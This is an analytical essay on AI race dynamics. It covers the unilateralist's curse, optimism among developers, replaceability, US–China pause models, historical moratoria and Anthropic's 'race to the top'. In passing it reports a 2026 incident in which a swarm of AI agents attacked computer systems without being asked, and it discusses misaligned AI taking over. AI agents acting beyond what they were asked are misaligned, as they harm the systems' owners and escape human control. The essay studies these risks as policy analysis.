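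Actors who can't communicate can correct for the curse on their own. Bidders at an auction face a similar problem, because the winner is often whoever most overestimated the item's value. A sensible bidder asks what the item is probably worth if everyone else values it less, and bids accordingly. A developer can likewise ask what it would believe about a launch if every other developer had decided against it, because its own decision makes the difference only in that case.

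In one example, the true values of possible projects vary as much as the errors in developers' estimates do. A lone developer should go ahead if its estimate is above zero, but each of two developers should require an estimate above 0.54, and each of four an estimate above 1. If four developers raise their threshold from zero to 1, the chance that at least one launches a system worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%. The chance that at least one launches a system worth +1 is still about 94%.

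Each of the four developers could argue that its own decision makes no difference because others will launch anyway, and all four could be wrong.

The remaining approach, "comply in action, defy in thought", lets developers keep their own opinions but leaves the decision to someone else. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would reduce the five developers' chance of a mistaken launch from 58% to 16%, and a majority vote would reduce it to 3%. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research that combined DNA from different sources. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975. National laws can also take the decision away from individual developers within a country, but the most optimistic country may then allow what the others forbid.

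Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to take a step only because they once judged it a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote among those who can take the step leaves these people out. For example, a vote among the leading frontier AI companies would exclude everyone who thought about starting one and decided it was too dangerous.

### When the dissenter is right

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing that the American military position in Vietnam was hopeless. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would do harm, so he would have kept quiet if he had followed an imaginary vote among them. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives more examples, including Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their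 hands. It argues that dissenters already face enough pressure to conform without a new principle adding to it.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that following their principle of conformity throughout history might not have made the world better. They reply that people may be more likely to remember the mavericks who were right than those who were wrong. An earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), also raises the problem that conformity helps groups that are already powerful. For example, mafia bosses who deferred to each other would run a more stable cartel. AI companies that deferred to each other could agree to slow down, but they could also agree to keep quiet about a danger.

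Conformity can also destroy the independent judgement that makes a group's opinion valuable. A commenter on the essay imagined a population in which 90% of people take their views from one guru, so a huge majority reflects only one person's judgement. The commenter advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally".

How much someone should defer to others depends on what happens after a mistake. Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that institutions often control the curse already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most where such protection is missing, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says that future AI fits all three categories. By this reasoning, a company about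 to launch a powerful system has much more reason to defer to others than an employee who wants to warn the public about it.

### Who joins and who leaves

The five developers in the example differ only by chance, but people choose whether to work on AI. Suppose a large population's estimates of AI's value are centred on the true figure of −1, with the usual error, and everyone with an estimate above zero joins an AI company. About 16% join. Their average estimate is about +0.5, and each of them has overestimated the value by more than 1, although the population's average estimate is correct and nobody is biased.

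A company also becomes more optimistic when its doubters leave, even if nobody changes their mind. The physicist Joseph Rotblat helped start Britain's atomic bomb project because he feared Germany was building a bomb. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding he had overestimated the German threat, and the work continued without him.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, saying that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reports that he was leaving the industry. According to Fortune (2026), several researchers had resigned with similar warnings in earlier years, mostly about OpenAI. Ethics Unwrapped reported in early 2025 that nearly half of OpenAI's safety staff had left.

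Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that selection for optimism began with the founders. They write that some people in 2015 already worried that controlling superintelligence would be as hard as launching rockets, and that "none of them founded OpenAI".

Many worried people have stayed, however. In July 2026, AI company employees signed a call for tools to pace AI development. A GitHub user's copy of the list from 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Amodei, Coxon, Hubinger and OpenAI's chief scientist all signed. When Coxon resigned, Hubinger stayed, though he publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

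These companies evidently employ some people who don't think AI is safe. According to Stanciuc, Coxon thinks researchers see the hazards clearly and continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. If so, the people who stay may be unusual more for thinking that leaving wouldn't reduce the risk than for thinking the risk is low.

### Selected or biased?

A developer's estimate may be too high by chance or because the developer wants it to be true, and these errors need different remedies. If all five developers overestimate the launch's value by 1 on average, each launches by mistake 50% of the time and at least one does so 97% of the time. Pooling their estimates does little to correct this bias, because even the average is above zero half the time. The developers would need to hear from people who have nothing to gain, or to have less to gain themselves.

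Developers have a great deal to gain. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Anthropic's coming stock market flotation could value the company at $2 trillion. At that price, 0.001% of its shares would be worth $20 million. Developers also stand to gain prestige and the pleasure of solving the kind of problem that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer called "technically sweet".

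Self-interest doesn't always distort what people believe. Ethics Unwrapped recounts that an employee of an AI start-up put the chance of AI ending life as we know it at 50%, and explained that in the meantime he got "a nice house and car". He was perhaps selfish, but motivated reasoning hadn't led him to lower his estimate of the risk.

People sometimes deceive themselves at their own expense. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Thomas Midgley, who insisted that leaded petrol was safe and gave himself lead poisoning. They also note that AI researchers now often justify their work by pointing to China, which nobody did when OpenAI began. That looks like a reason found after the fact, although Chinese competition has become more serious since then.

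Outsiders can't easily tell what AI developers really believe. In a post reprinted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears in the press but express them in private. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect nearly the opposite, that some of those who talk about the end of the world don't feel that it could really happen.

Surveys might settle part of this question, but the best ones cover AI researchers in general rather than the developers who set the pace. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers that 4,260 AI researchers gave in mid-2024. Only 9% thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier poll. The gap could exist because optimists are more likely to become AI researchers, but bias or better knowledge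 of the technology could also explain it. About 3% of the researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, and Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share was much the same in universities and in industry.

This is evidence against the idea that company salaries make researchers stop worrying, but it is weak. Someone can put the risk of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation. Also, more than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organizations, and those in industry may not have worked near the frontier.

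Some developers may be optimistic partly because they know little about AI safety, as well as because they have a motive to be. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. This could be a selection effect, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

Estimates of AI risk can vary greatly depending on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found a median estimate of around 50% among a self-selected Harvard audience, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. Some researchers had also opted out of that earlier survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part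 because he thought its questions assumed a doomer's point of view.

To separate selection from bias, researchers would have to ask the same people for their estimates before they joined a frontier company and again after they had something to lose. None of these surveys did this. AIWI, a non-profit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, has invited staff at six leading companies to answer an anonymous survey, but its questions are about raising concerns and the obstacles to doing so, not how likely staff think a catastrophe is.

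## If one company or country stops, will another build it anyway?

Coxon thinks worried researchers keep working because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. This is a belief about replaceability, the share of an actor's work that others would do if it stopped. If replaceability is 100%, a company that closes changes only who builds AI. If it is 70%, rivals do 70% of the lost work, and the rest happens later or never.

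Somebody will probably build advanced AI eventually. People often conclude from this that stopping changes nothing, but one company's departure could still matter by causing a delay. Suppose it delays superintelligence by three months, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. The delay lowers the risk to about 19.5%. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that reduction would save about 40 million lives in expectation. But about 15 million people die every three months, and earlier success might have saved some of them, so the delay could be good or bad on balance. Either way, the effect would be very large.

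Whether someone else would do the work also depends on who stops. A company can usually replace an engineer who resigns with someone who may be nearly as good. A frontier company is harder to replace because there are only a handful of them, and a country with most of the world's advanced chips is harder still, so the claim that "someone else would do it" can be badly wrong about a government.

### One lab out of three

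Gan's model of three racing labs gives some idea of what a single company can achieve. All three begin by using 50% of their computing power for capability research, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan then holds one lab to a lower share and lets the other two choose their own speed.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if only one lab slows | Risk if a rule binds all three | Part of the rule's benefit achieved |
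|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

When one lab almost stops, its rivals slow only part of the way, from 50% to 35%, and finish takeoff in about 20 months instead of 18. This achieves 27% of the benefit of a common rule. Gan stresses the shortfall, but 27% is not much less than the third one might roughly expect from one lab in three. The rivals also slow down instead of taking up the work that the restrained lab gives up, which is the opposite of what the replaceability argument predicts.

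However, the lab that holds back is worse off. Its chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to about 1%. By the model's formulas, its expected payoff falls by about a fifth even though catastrophe is now less likely, while each rival's payoff more than doubles. A company might still hold back if it cared about the risk to everybody, but not if it cared only about its own returns.

Most of the improvement comes from assuming that each lab creates a third of the danger. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%, and their slowing lowers it by only another four points. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, the danger depends on the most advanced system. Under that assumption, one lab's absence removes no danger directly, and the risk with two rivals at 35% would still be about 71%.

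Rivals might even speed up. When one lab drops back, the others are more likely to win and so have more to lose in a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to be careful. But they also have a reason to hurry, because a month's lead raises a lab's chance of winning by more with two serious contenders than with three. In Gan's model, a small step back by one of three labs makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times each lab's ordinary business. The baseline sets the prize at exactly three times, so rivals barely react to slight restraint. With four labs, the prize has to be worth more than eight times each lab's ordinary business for the others to slow down.

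The model also assumes that chips don't move between labs. If a real company closed, rivals would hire many of its engineers and rent many of its data centers. A company that slows down but stays in business keeps those resources from its rivals, so they may find it harder to make up for the lost progress than if the company had closed.

### Slowing by as much as the lead

The premise is more serious when applied to countries, because no government can impose a common rule on both the United States and China. When Bessent said, as Axios reported, that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause," he treated Chinese development as something American policy can't change. There is some evidence for this. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a one-sided moratorium, cites the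 Chinese company Alibaba, whose head has announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

Amodei's argument is stronger than Bessent's because it leaves some room for slowing down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarizes his view that democracies can slow AI development only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, China takes the lead. Amodei warns that Chinese projects might then lose control of their AI through carelessness, or keep control of it and dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

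Suppose American companies would reach a dangerous level of AI in 24 months and Chinese companies in 30. Under Amodei's rule, America can spend at most six months on safety. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, six months lowers it to 47%. If safety work halves it each year, six months lowers it to 35%. The rule therefore allows a useful delay only if safety research is going very well or the lead is long.

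Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop, but he asks what the lead consists of. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and drones, and a slightly better model doesn't by itself win a war. He also accuses Amodei of worrying that AI will escape human control and then assuming that China's AI will obey orders. That isn't quite fair, since Amodei covers both possibilities, but the two possibilities point to different policies. If the main danger is that China will lose control of its AI, China's leaders are in danger too and have their own reason to stop.

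The lead may also be larger than it looks. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than a research lead of a few months. As AI does more of the research, extra computing power increasingly means faster progress, so America might lose little by pacing its development. Anthropic also describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial. Parrack considers several ways the advantage could fail, including weak export controls and China pooling its chips while American companies compete with each other. Another worry is that a country relying on its chips to catch up would have to rush late in the race, when AI is most dangerous.

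Followers may also depend on the leader. The essay *America First* asks how much of each foreign release builds on what American models have already made public. If much of it does, an American slowdown would slow everyone else too, and the lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. The essay calls this speculation and suggests measuring it. Without that measurement, the lead limit treats the rival's arrival date as fixed, when it could partly depend on the leader's.

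### A few months or many years

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want to slow down, but they disagree about how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and in November that the right choices could make it "very small". Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project on 1 December, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that getting the risk that low would take many years. America's lead is much shorter than that, so reducing the risk that far probably requires an international agreement.

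Under Bostrom's assumptions about safety progress, bringing a 20% risk down to 1% takes 28 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, and more than four years if it falls by 50% a year. One of Amodei's main proposals is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a much stronger model to help build its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

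The AI Futures Project wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. It says America should resume only if talks fail and China's government seems set on racing whatever happens. Even then, America should go "as slowly as possible without losing to China", while trying to slow China down. The dialogue described in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), on testing methods and incident alerts, is much more modest than talks on a joint slowdown.

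Lifland's fallback is very close to Amodei's lead limit, but the two men differ mainly on when to accept it. Amodei rules out a pause now, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, while Lifland would first find out whether China can be persuaded. Amodei would also seek coordination with China, but he would keep developing AI and restricting chip exports in the meantime.

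### What would the winner win?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that racing is bad even for the country likely to win. They identify four assumptions behind the case for a national race:

1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world.
3. A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
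4. Some other actor is racing or probably will.

They begin by granting all four and argue that racing still creates too many dangers. Misaligned AI might take over, or someone might use obedient AI to seize power. A country that feared defeat might start a war to prevent it. Rapid change might set off a chain of social breakdowns, or people might gradually hand over so much to AI that they could no longer take it back. Their threshold for a catastrophe, at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, is lower than the one used here.

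They emphasize that these dangers rest on largely separate assumptions, so doubting one gives little reason to doubt the others. If each of the five had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 23%. Completely solving alignment would remove the first danger, but the chance of at least one of the other four would still be 19%. So a government that expects to win because its engineers are careful has dealt with only part of the problem.

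They then question the second and fourth assumptions. Being first may not allow a country to dominate the others, which would make winning less valuable. They concede that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and argue that deterrence and offers of cooperation can change what the opponent does. Their case is therefore weakest against someone who, like Bessent, is already sure that China will race. Such a person is unlikely to find the alternatives persuasive without first changing their mind about China.

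In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines the same reasoning as an argument against safety laws. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it falsely promises three benefits: a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater security. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Giving up safety rules for such a short-lived lead looks like a bad trade. He also argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that deregulation weakens defenses against disinformation in the near term, biological weapons later and uncontrollable AI after that.

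Abiri's evidence on the shrinking gap supports both sides. If rivals catch up within months, winning is worth less, but a country that slows down can also lose its lead quickly. His argument supports keeping safety rules that cause a few weeks' delay much more strongly than it supports a pause lasting years.

### When pausing serves a country's own interest

Roussel and colleagues go further than these critics and ask when two self-interested countries would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, each country either pauses to make its AI as safe as possible or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their choices depend on four quantities:

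- **The capability gap** between the countries, from zero upwards.
- **The winner's advantage**, from 0, where losing is no worse than winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence**, C, measured against the value of winning safely, which counts as 1.
- **Technological uncertainty**, which makes it harder to tell who will win.

A simplified example with invented odds shows how these factors interact. Suppose the loser gets nothing, and catastrophe can happen only if a racing country wins. If two equal rivals both race or both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it wins 80% of the time. If one country is already ahead, it wins 95% of the time when both make the same choice and 80% of the time when it pauses while the other races.

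| Position | Cost of catastrophe (C) | Stable outcome | Name in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | Below 1.5 | Both race | Preemption |
| Equal rivals | 1.5 to 7.5 | Both pause or both race | Trust |
| Equal rivals | Above 7.5 | Both pause | Safe Harmony |
| Clear leader | About 0.1 to 4 | Leader pauses, laggard races | Subversion |
| Clear leader | Above 4 | Both pause | Safe Harmony |

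If two equal rivals both pause, each gets 0.5. A country that breaks the pause gets 0.68 from its chance of a safe win, minus 0.12 × C for the added risk, so breaking the pause is worthwhile only if C is below 1.5. If the loser of a safe race received 0.3 instead of nothing, C would have to be below 0.75. Sharing the benefits of AI therefore makes a pause easier to keep, as it did for developers in the earlier models.

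The answer depends heavily on C, how bad catastrophe would be relative to how good success would be. In this report's first example, C is 10 and both countries pause in either position. For Bostrom's average person, who has 40 years to lose and 1,360 to gain, C is only 0.03, and equal rivals race. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are probably rising. They cite expert warnings and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe, but polls of citizens are weak evidence of what their leaders will do. Bessent's statement that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead implies a very high estimate of the winner's advantage, which makes racing more likely.

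A country that observes a "moratorium" in this model can still win, and if it does, its AI is safe. Pausing can therefore be worthwhile even against a rival that races. If pausing meant certain defeat, Tan's cancellation effect would apply, and racing would be better at any value of C. The model thus offers more direct support for careful development by a country with a real chance of winning than for stopping permanently.

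### A belief that creates its own evidence

The claim that a rival will race can become true because people believe it. In the earlier game between X and Y, when a catastrophe reduced each developer's payoff by 200, a developer did better to pace if it thought its rival was more than 62% likely to pace. Suppose both put the chance at 60%. Both race, and each sees the other racing and concludes that it was right to race. If both had started at 65%, both would have paced, and each would have concluded just as confidently that it was right to pace.

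A rival's behavior during a race is therefore poor evidence of how likely it is to go ahead if we stop, which is the only probability that matters to the decision. In the example where continuing was worth −120, stopping was better as long as that probability was below 52%. If a rival is 95% likely to go ahead while we race but 50% likely to if we stop, someone who used the 95% figure would mistakenly continue.

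Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, compared the situation in *Time* that year to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but each person is tempted to run for fear that somebody else will, and if the ice breaks they all drown.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that this loop is still avoidable, that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that America should take care not to provoke it. Alibaba's plan shows that at least one Chinese company wants to reach superintelligence, but a company's ambition is different from a national race that puts speed above everything else.

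But China may not see an American slowdown as restraint. In Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, Chinese experts said that Americans who want to slow AI and Americans who refuse to stop it both want to contain China. They have some grounds for this, because Amodei's plan combines slower development with continued limits on China's access to chips. A large American lead could also frighten China into acting. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics, a research group, that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

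None of this proves that China would stop if America did. The belief that China would keep racing could be self-fulfilling and still be correct, in which case America would lose its lead by waiting for China to stop. But a pause shorter than the lead would let America test this belief and resume if China kept racing, without falling behind. Amodei's own limit would allow this test if the lead is long enough for China to notice the pause and respond. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed "absolutely correct". He also expected both countries to keep pushing "absent very strong evidence of danger", which leaves open what they would do if they had such evidence.

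### Where restraint held and where it failed

Grace argues in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that people who worry about AI give up too easily on slowing it down. Societies have slowed or refused many technologies that seemed valuable, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus for about three decades, although the bacterium kills around half a million people a year. She also doubts that the incentive to build dangerous AI is as strong as people assume, because its makers would gain nothing from an AI that destroyed them.

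Her examples show that people do sometimes turn down profitable technologies. Restraint isn't always wise, as the vaccine case shows, and few of her examples involve rival powers who think that the first to succeed could dominate the other. Two cases from biology, which began within a few years of each other, help to show when restraint lasts.

In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, laboratories around the world complied with this moratorium, which ended at the Asilomar conference. In 1976 the main American funding agency turned the precautions agreed there into formal guidelines.

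The other is the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons and came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit to the program until 1992.

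The biologists had much less to gain by cheating. Scientists build careers by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed the breach to colleagues, journals and funding agencies. The biologists were also giving up only a few kinds of experiment for a short time, with a good chance of resuming them under agreed rules. The commercial biotechnology industry barely existed, and no government thought its survival depended on the results.

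A biological weapon keeps its military value even if nothing about it is published, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to look for secret weapons. It also asked countries to give up these weapons permanently. The United States had renounced them in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet program who later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were still making them in secret. He changed his mind only after visiting American sites in December 1991. The United States had in fact stopped, but the people in the Soviet program whom its example might have influenced couldn't see that.

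America's decision to stop did not prevent the Soviet program, so in this case a rival did go ahead anyway. But America lost little by keeping its word, because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A country that expects the winner of an AI race to dominate the world would find a similar breach much harder to tolerate.

AI development shares features with both cases. Training a frontier model takes large data centers that a rival can see in satellite images, and companies have to release their models to earn most of their money. But a laboratory can keep its strongest system and its best research methods secret, and a visitor to a data center can't tell by looking at the chips whether they are serving customers or training a new model.

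## Does it help when a more careful developer joins the race?

A company that can't stop its rivals may still be able to change how they build AI. Amodei bases his case for Anthropic on this hope and calls the strategy a "race to the top". His argument could hold even if Anthropic isn't the first to reach advanced AI.

The strategy follows from Amodei's view, described earlier, that developers can change how risky AI is. He gives examples in his November 2026 essay. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer adds. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the company holds it back when something looks wrong. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly.

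Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) adds that safety researchers need the strongest models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it.

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the alignment of that year's models was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If so, safety researchers learned less from being at the frontier in 2023 than Anthropic had suggested. The company could reply that it needed those years to build up its staff and methods, but it was already adding to the competition then, well before most of the research could produce useful results.

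The race to the top is meant to influence rivals in several ways. They can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses can help the public and governments oversee the whole industry. Rivals may also copy good practices to compete for staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people tell them this. He adds that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

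### What has to be true

In the earlier example, whoever reached advanced AI first settled the outcome for everyone, with a 20% risk of catastrophe for the careful developer and 30% for its rival. Suppose the careful developer is a newcomer. Let w be its chance of getting there first, s the number of percentage points by which its example lowers its rivals' risk, and a the number of points that the extra hurry adds to everyone's risk. Its entry lowers the total risk if

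10 × w + (1 − w) × s > a

The newcomer's own care, worth 10 points, helps only if the newcomer wins, and its influence on rivals helps only if one of them wins. The table shows some invented cases.

| Case | Newcomer's chance of being first | Points its example takes off rivals' risk | Points that hurry adds | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No newcomer | – | – | – | 30% |
| Rivals copy nothing | 1 in 3 | 0 | 5 | 31.7% |
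| Rivals copy good practices | 1 in 3 | 5 | 5 | 28.3% |
| Newcomer leads and the race speeds up | 1 in 2 | 6 | 10 | 32% |
| Newcomer stays behind the leaders | 1 in 10 | 4 | 1 | 26.4% |

A newcomer can make the world more dangerous by hurrying the race, even if it is clearly safer than its rivals. It can also make the world safer by influencing its rivals, even if it seldom wins. This influence helps only if the newcomer finds or adopts practices that its rivals lack, the rivals follow them in their daily work as well as on paper, and the practices keep working on much more powerful systems. If any of these conditions fails, s is close to zero, but the race is still more hurried.

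Influence matters even more if any one developer's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If the existing companies together carry a 30% risk and a careful newcomer adds an independent 10% risk, the total rises to 37%. The newcomer would have to reduce the others' risk to about 22% just to return the total to 30%, either by influencing them or by using its own AI to defend against theirs.

### Two companies founded out of worry

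OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded partly to develop AI more carefully than the companies already doing it. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI in 2015, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Musk, another co-founder, had fallen out with Larry Page of Google, who called him a "specieist" for favoring humans over digital forms of life. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and in an email to Musk later released in a lawsuit, Altman wrote that if people were going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, in which the company worried about AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate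 safety precautions".

Anthropic followed in 2021. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* describes how Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and a group of OpenAI researchers left to build a rival focused on safety and business customers. Members of the group had led the training of GPT-3, one of the first modern large language models, at OpenAI. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* summarizes the new company's reasoning that powerful AI is coming whether or not safety-minded developers are at the frontier, so it is better for them to be there, and that competing on safety will lead other developers to raise their standards.

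OpenAI's founders were worried about Google, and OpenAI then gave Anthropic's founders a reason to start another company. Musk and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's co-founders, have since started AI companies of their own, and Sutskever named his Safe Superintelligence. Founding a safer company therefore added one competitor and also helped produce the founders of others.

### What rivals have copied

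Frontier safety frameworks are the clearest sign that safety practices spread between developers. In these documents, a company sets out which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic said in March 2023 that it planned to make commitments of this kind, and it published them that September. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. CA23 (2026), a strong critic of Anthropic, grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

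However, companies have only partly copied each other's safety practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published frameworks. Anthropic got 49% on governance, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25% and Amazon 21%. According to the study, companies could improve substantially by adopting what their peers already do, so many good practices had not spread two years after the first framework appeared. Published commitments may also not match what companies do internally, according to the study, so the scores measure only how well practices have spread on paper.

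A more recent example is the embedded evaluator, an outsider with an employee's access to a company's work. Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators in September 2026 without waiting for its rivals. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments made later that month, advocated similar steps across the industry. Anthropic may have influenced this, but governments and companies also had their own reason to want outside scrutiny. That summer, in what Amodei calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to.

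Anthropic has also used its position to influence the law. Amodei says it played a key role in SB 53, California's AI safety law, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. But lawmakers may also listen to a safety-minded company when its proposals are weak. In October 2026 a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices leaked to the press. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that companies don't circulate their ideal law, but he still thought the draft was a very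 bad sign because it suggested that Anthropic would be fairly content with a compromise he found unacceptable. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

### More money, more speed and a good name

Anthropic at first tried to limit how much it sped up the race. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but held it back and used it for safety research. It released Claude to the public only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable.

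By 2026 Anthropic was competing for the lead. City AM reported in June that it had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, above OpenAI's last reported valuation, and had become OpenAI's closest competitor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) describes the two companies trying to outdo each other's funding rounds, because whichever sold shares to the public first would have an immediate advantage in getting chips, data centers and staff. In September, Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow.

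Calvin listed Anthropic's contributions to the race, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing its own chips and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business. They are ordinary for a frontier company, so any strategy that depends on being at the frontier will add to the race in similar ways. One company's spending also isn't fully offset by lower spending at another. Investors who want a share of the leading AI company now have more leaders to choose from, and each company can use the other's spending to justify its own.

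A careful company can also make the race look more respectable. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organized in November 2026, accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". The signatories include Soares and Geoffrey Irving, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center's complaint that Anthropic warns about AI improving itself but presents this to investors as a core advantage.

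Safety researchers who join a more careful developer give others a reason to trust it. For example, Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. He may influence the model more from inside, but there is now one fewer independent voice outside the company. However, the public may take a warning more seriously when it comes from someone building the technology. When Coxon resigned, Fortune reported that Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, also wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

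### The world without them

Nobody can test how AI development would have gone without OpenAI, founded in 2015, or Anthropic, founded in 2021. Without a serious rival, Google might have moved slowly, or it might have built dangerous systems with less outside attention. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful, or only faster. Anthropic's rivals might have written safety frameworks even if it had never existed, since the British government asked leading companies for their safety policies ahead of its AI summit in November 2023.

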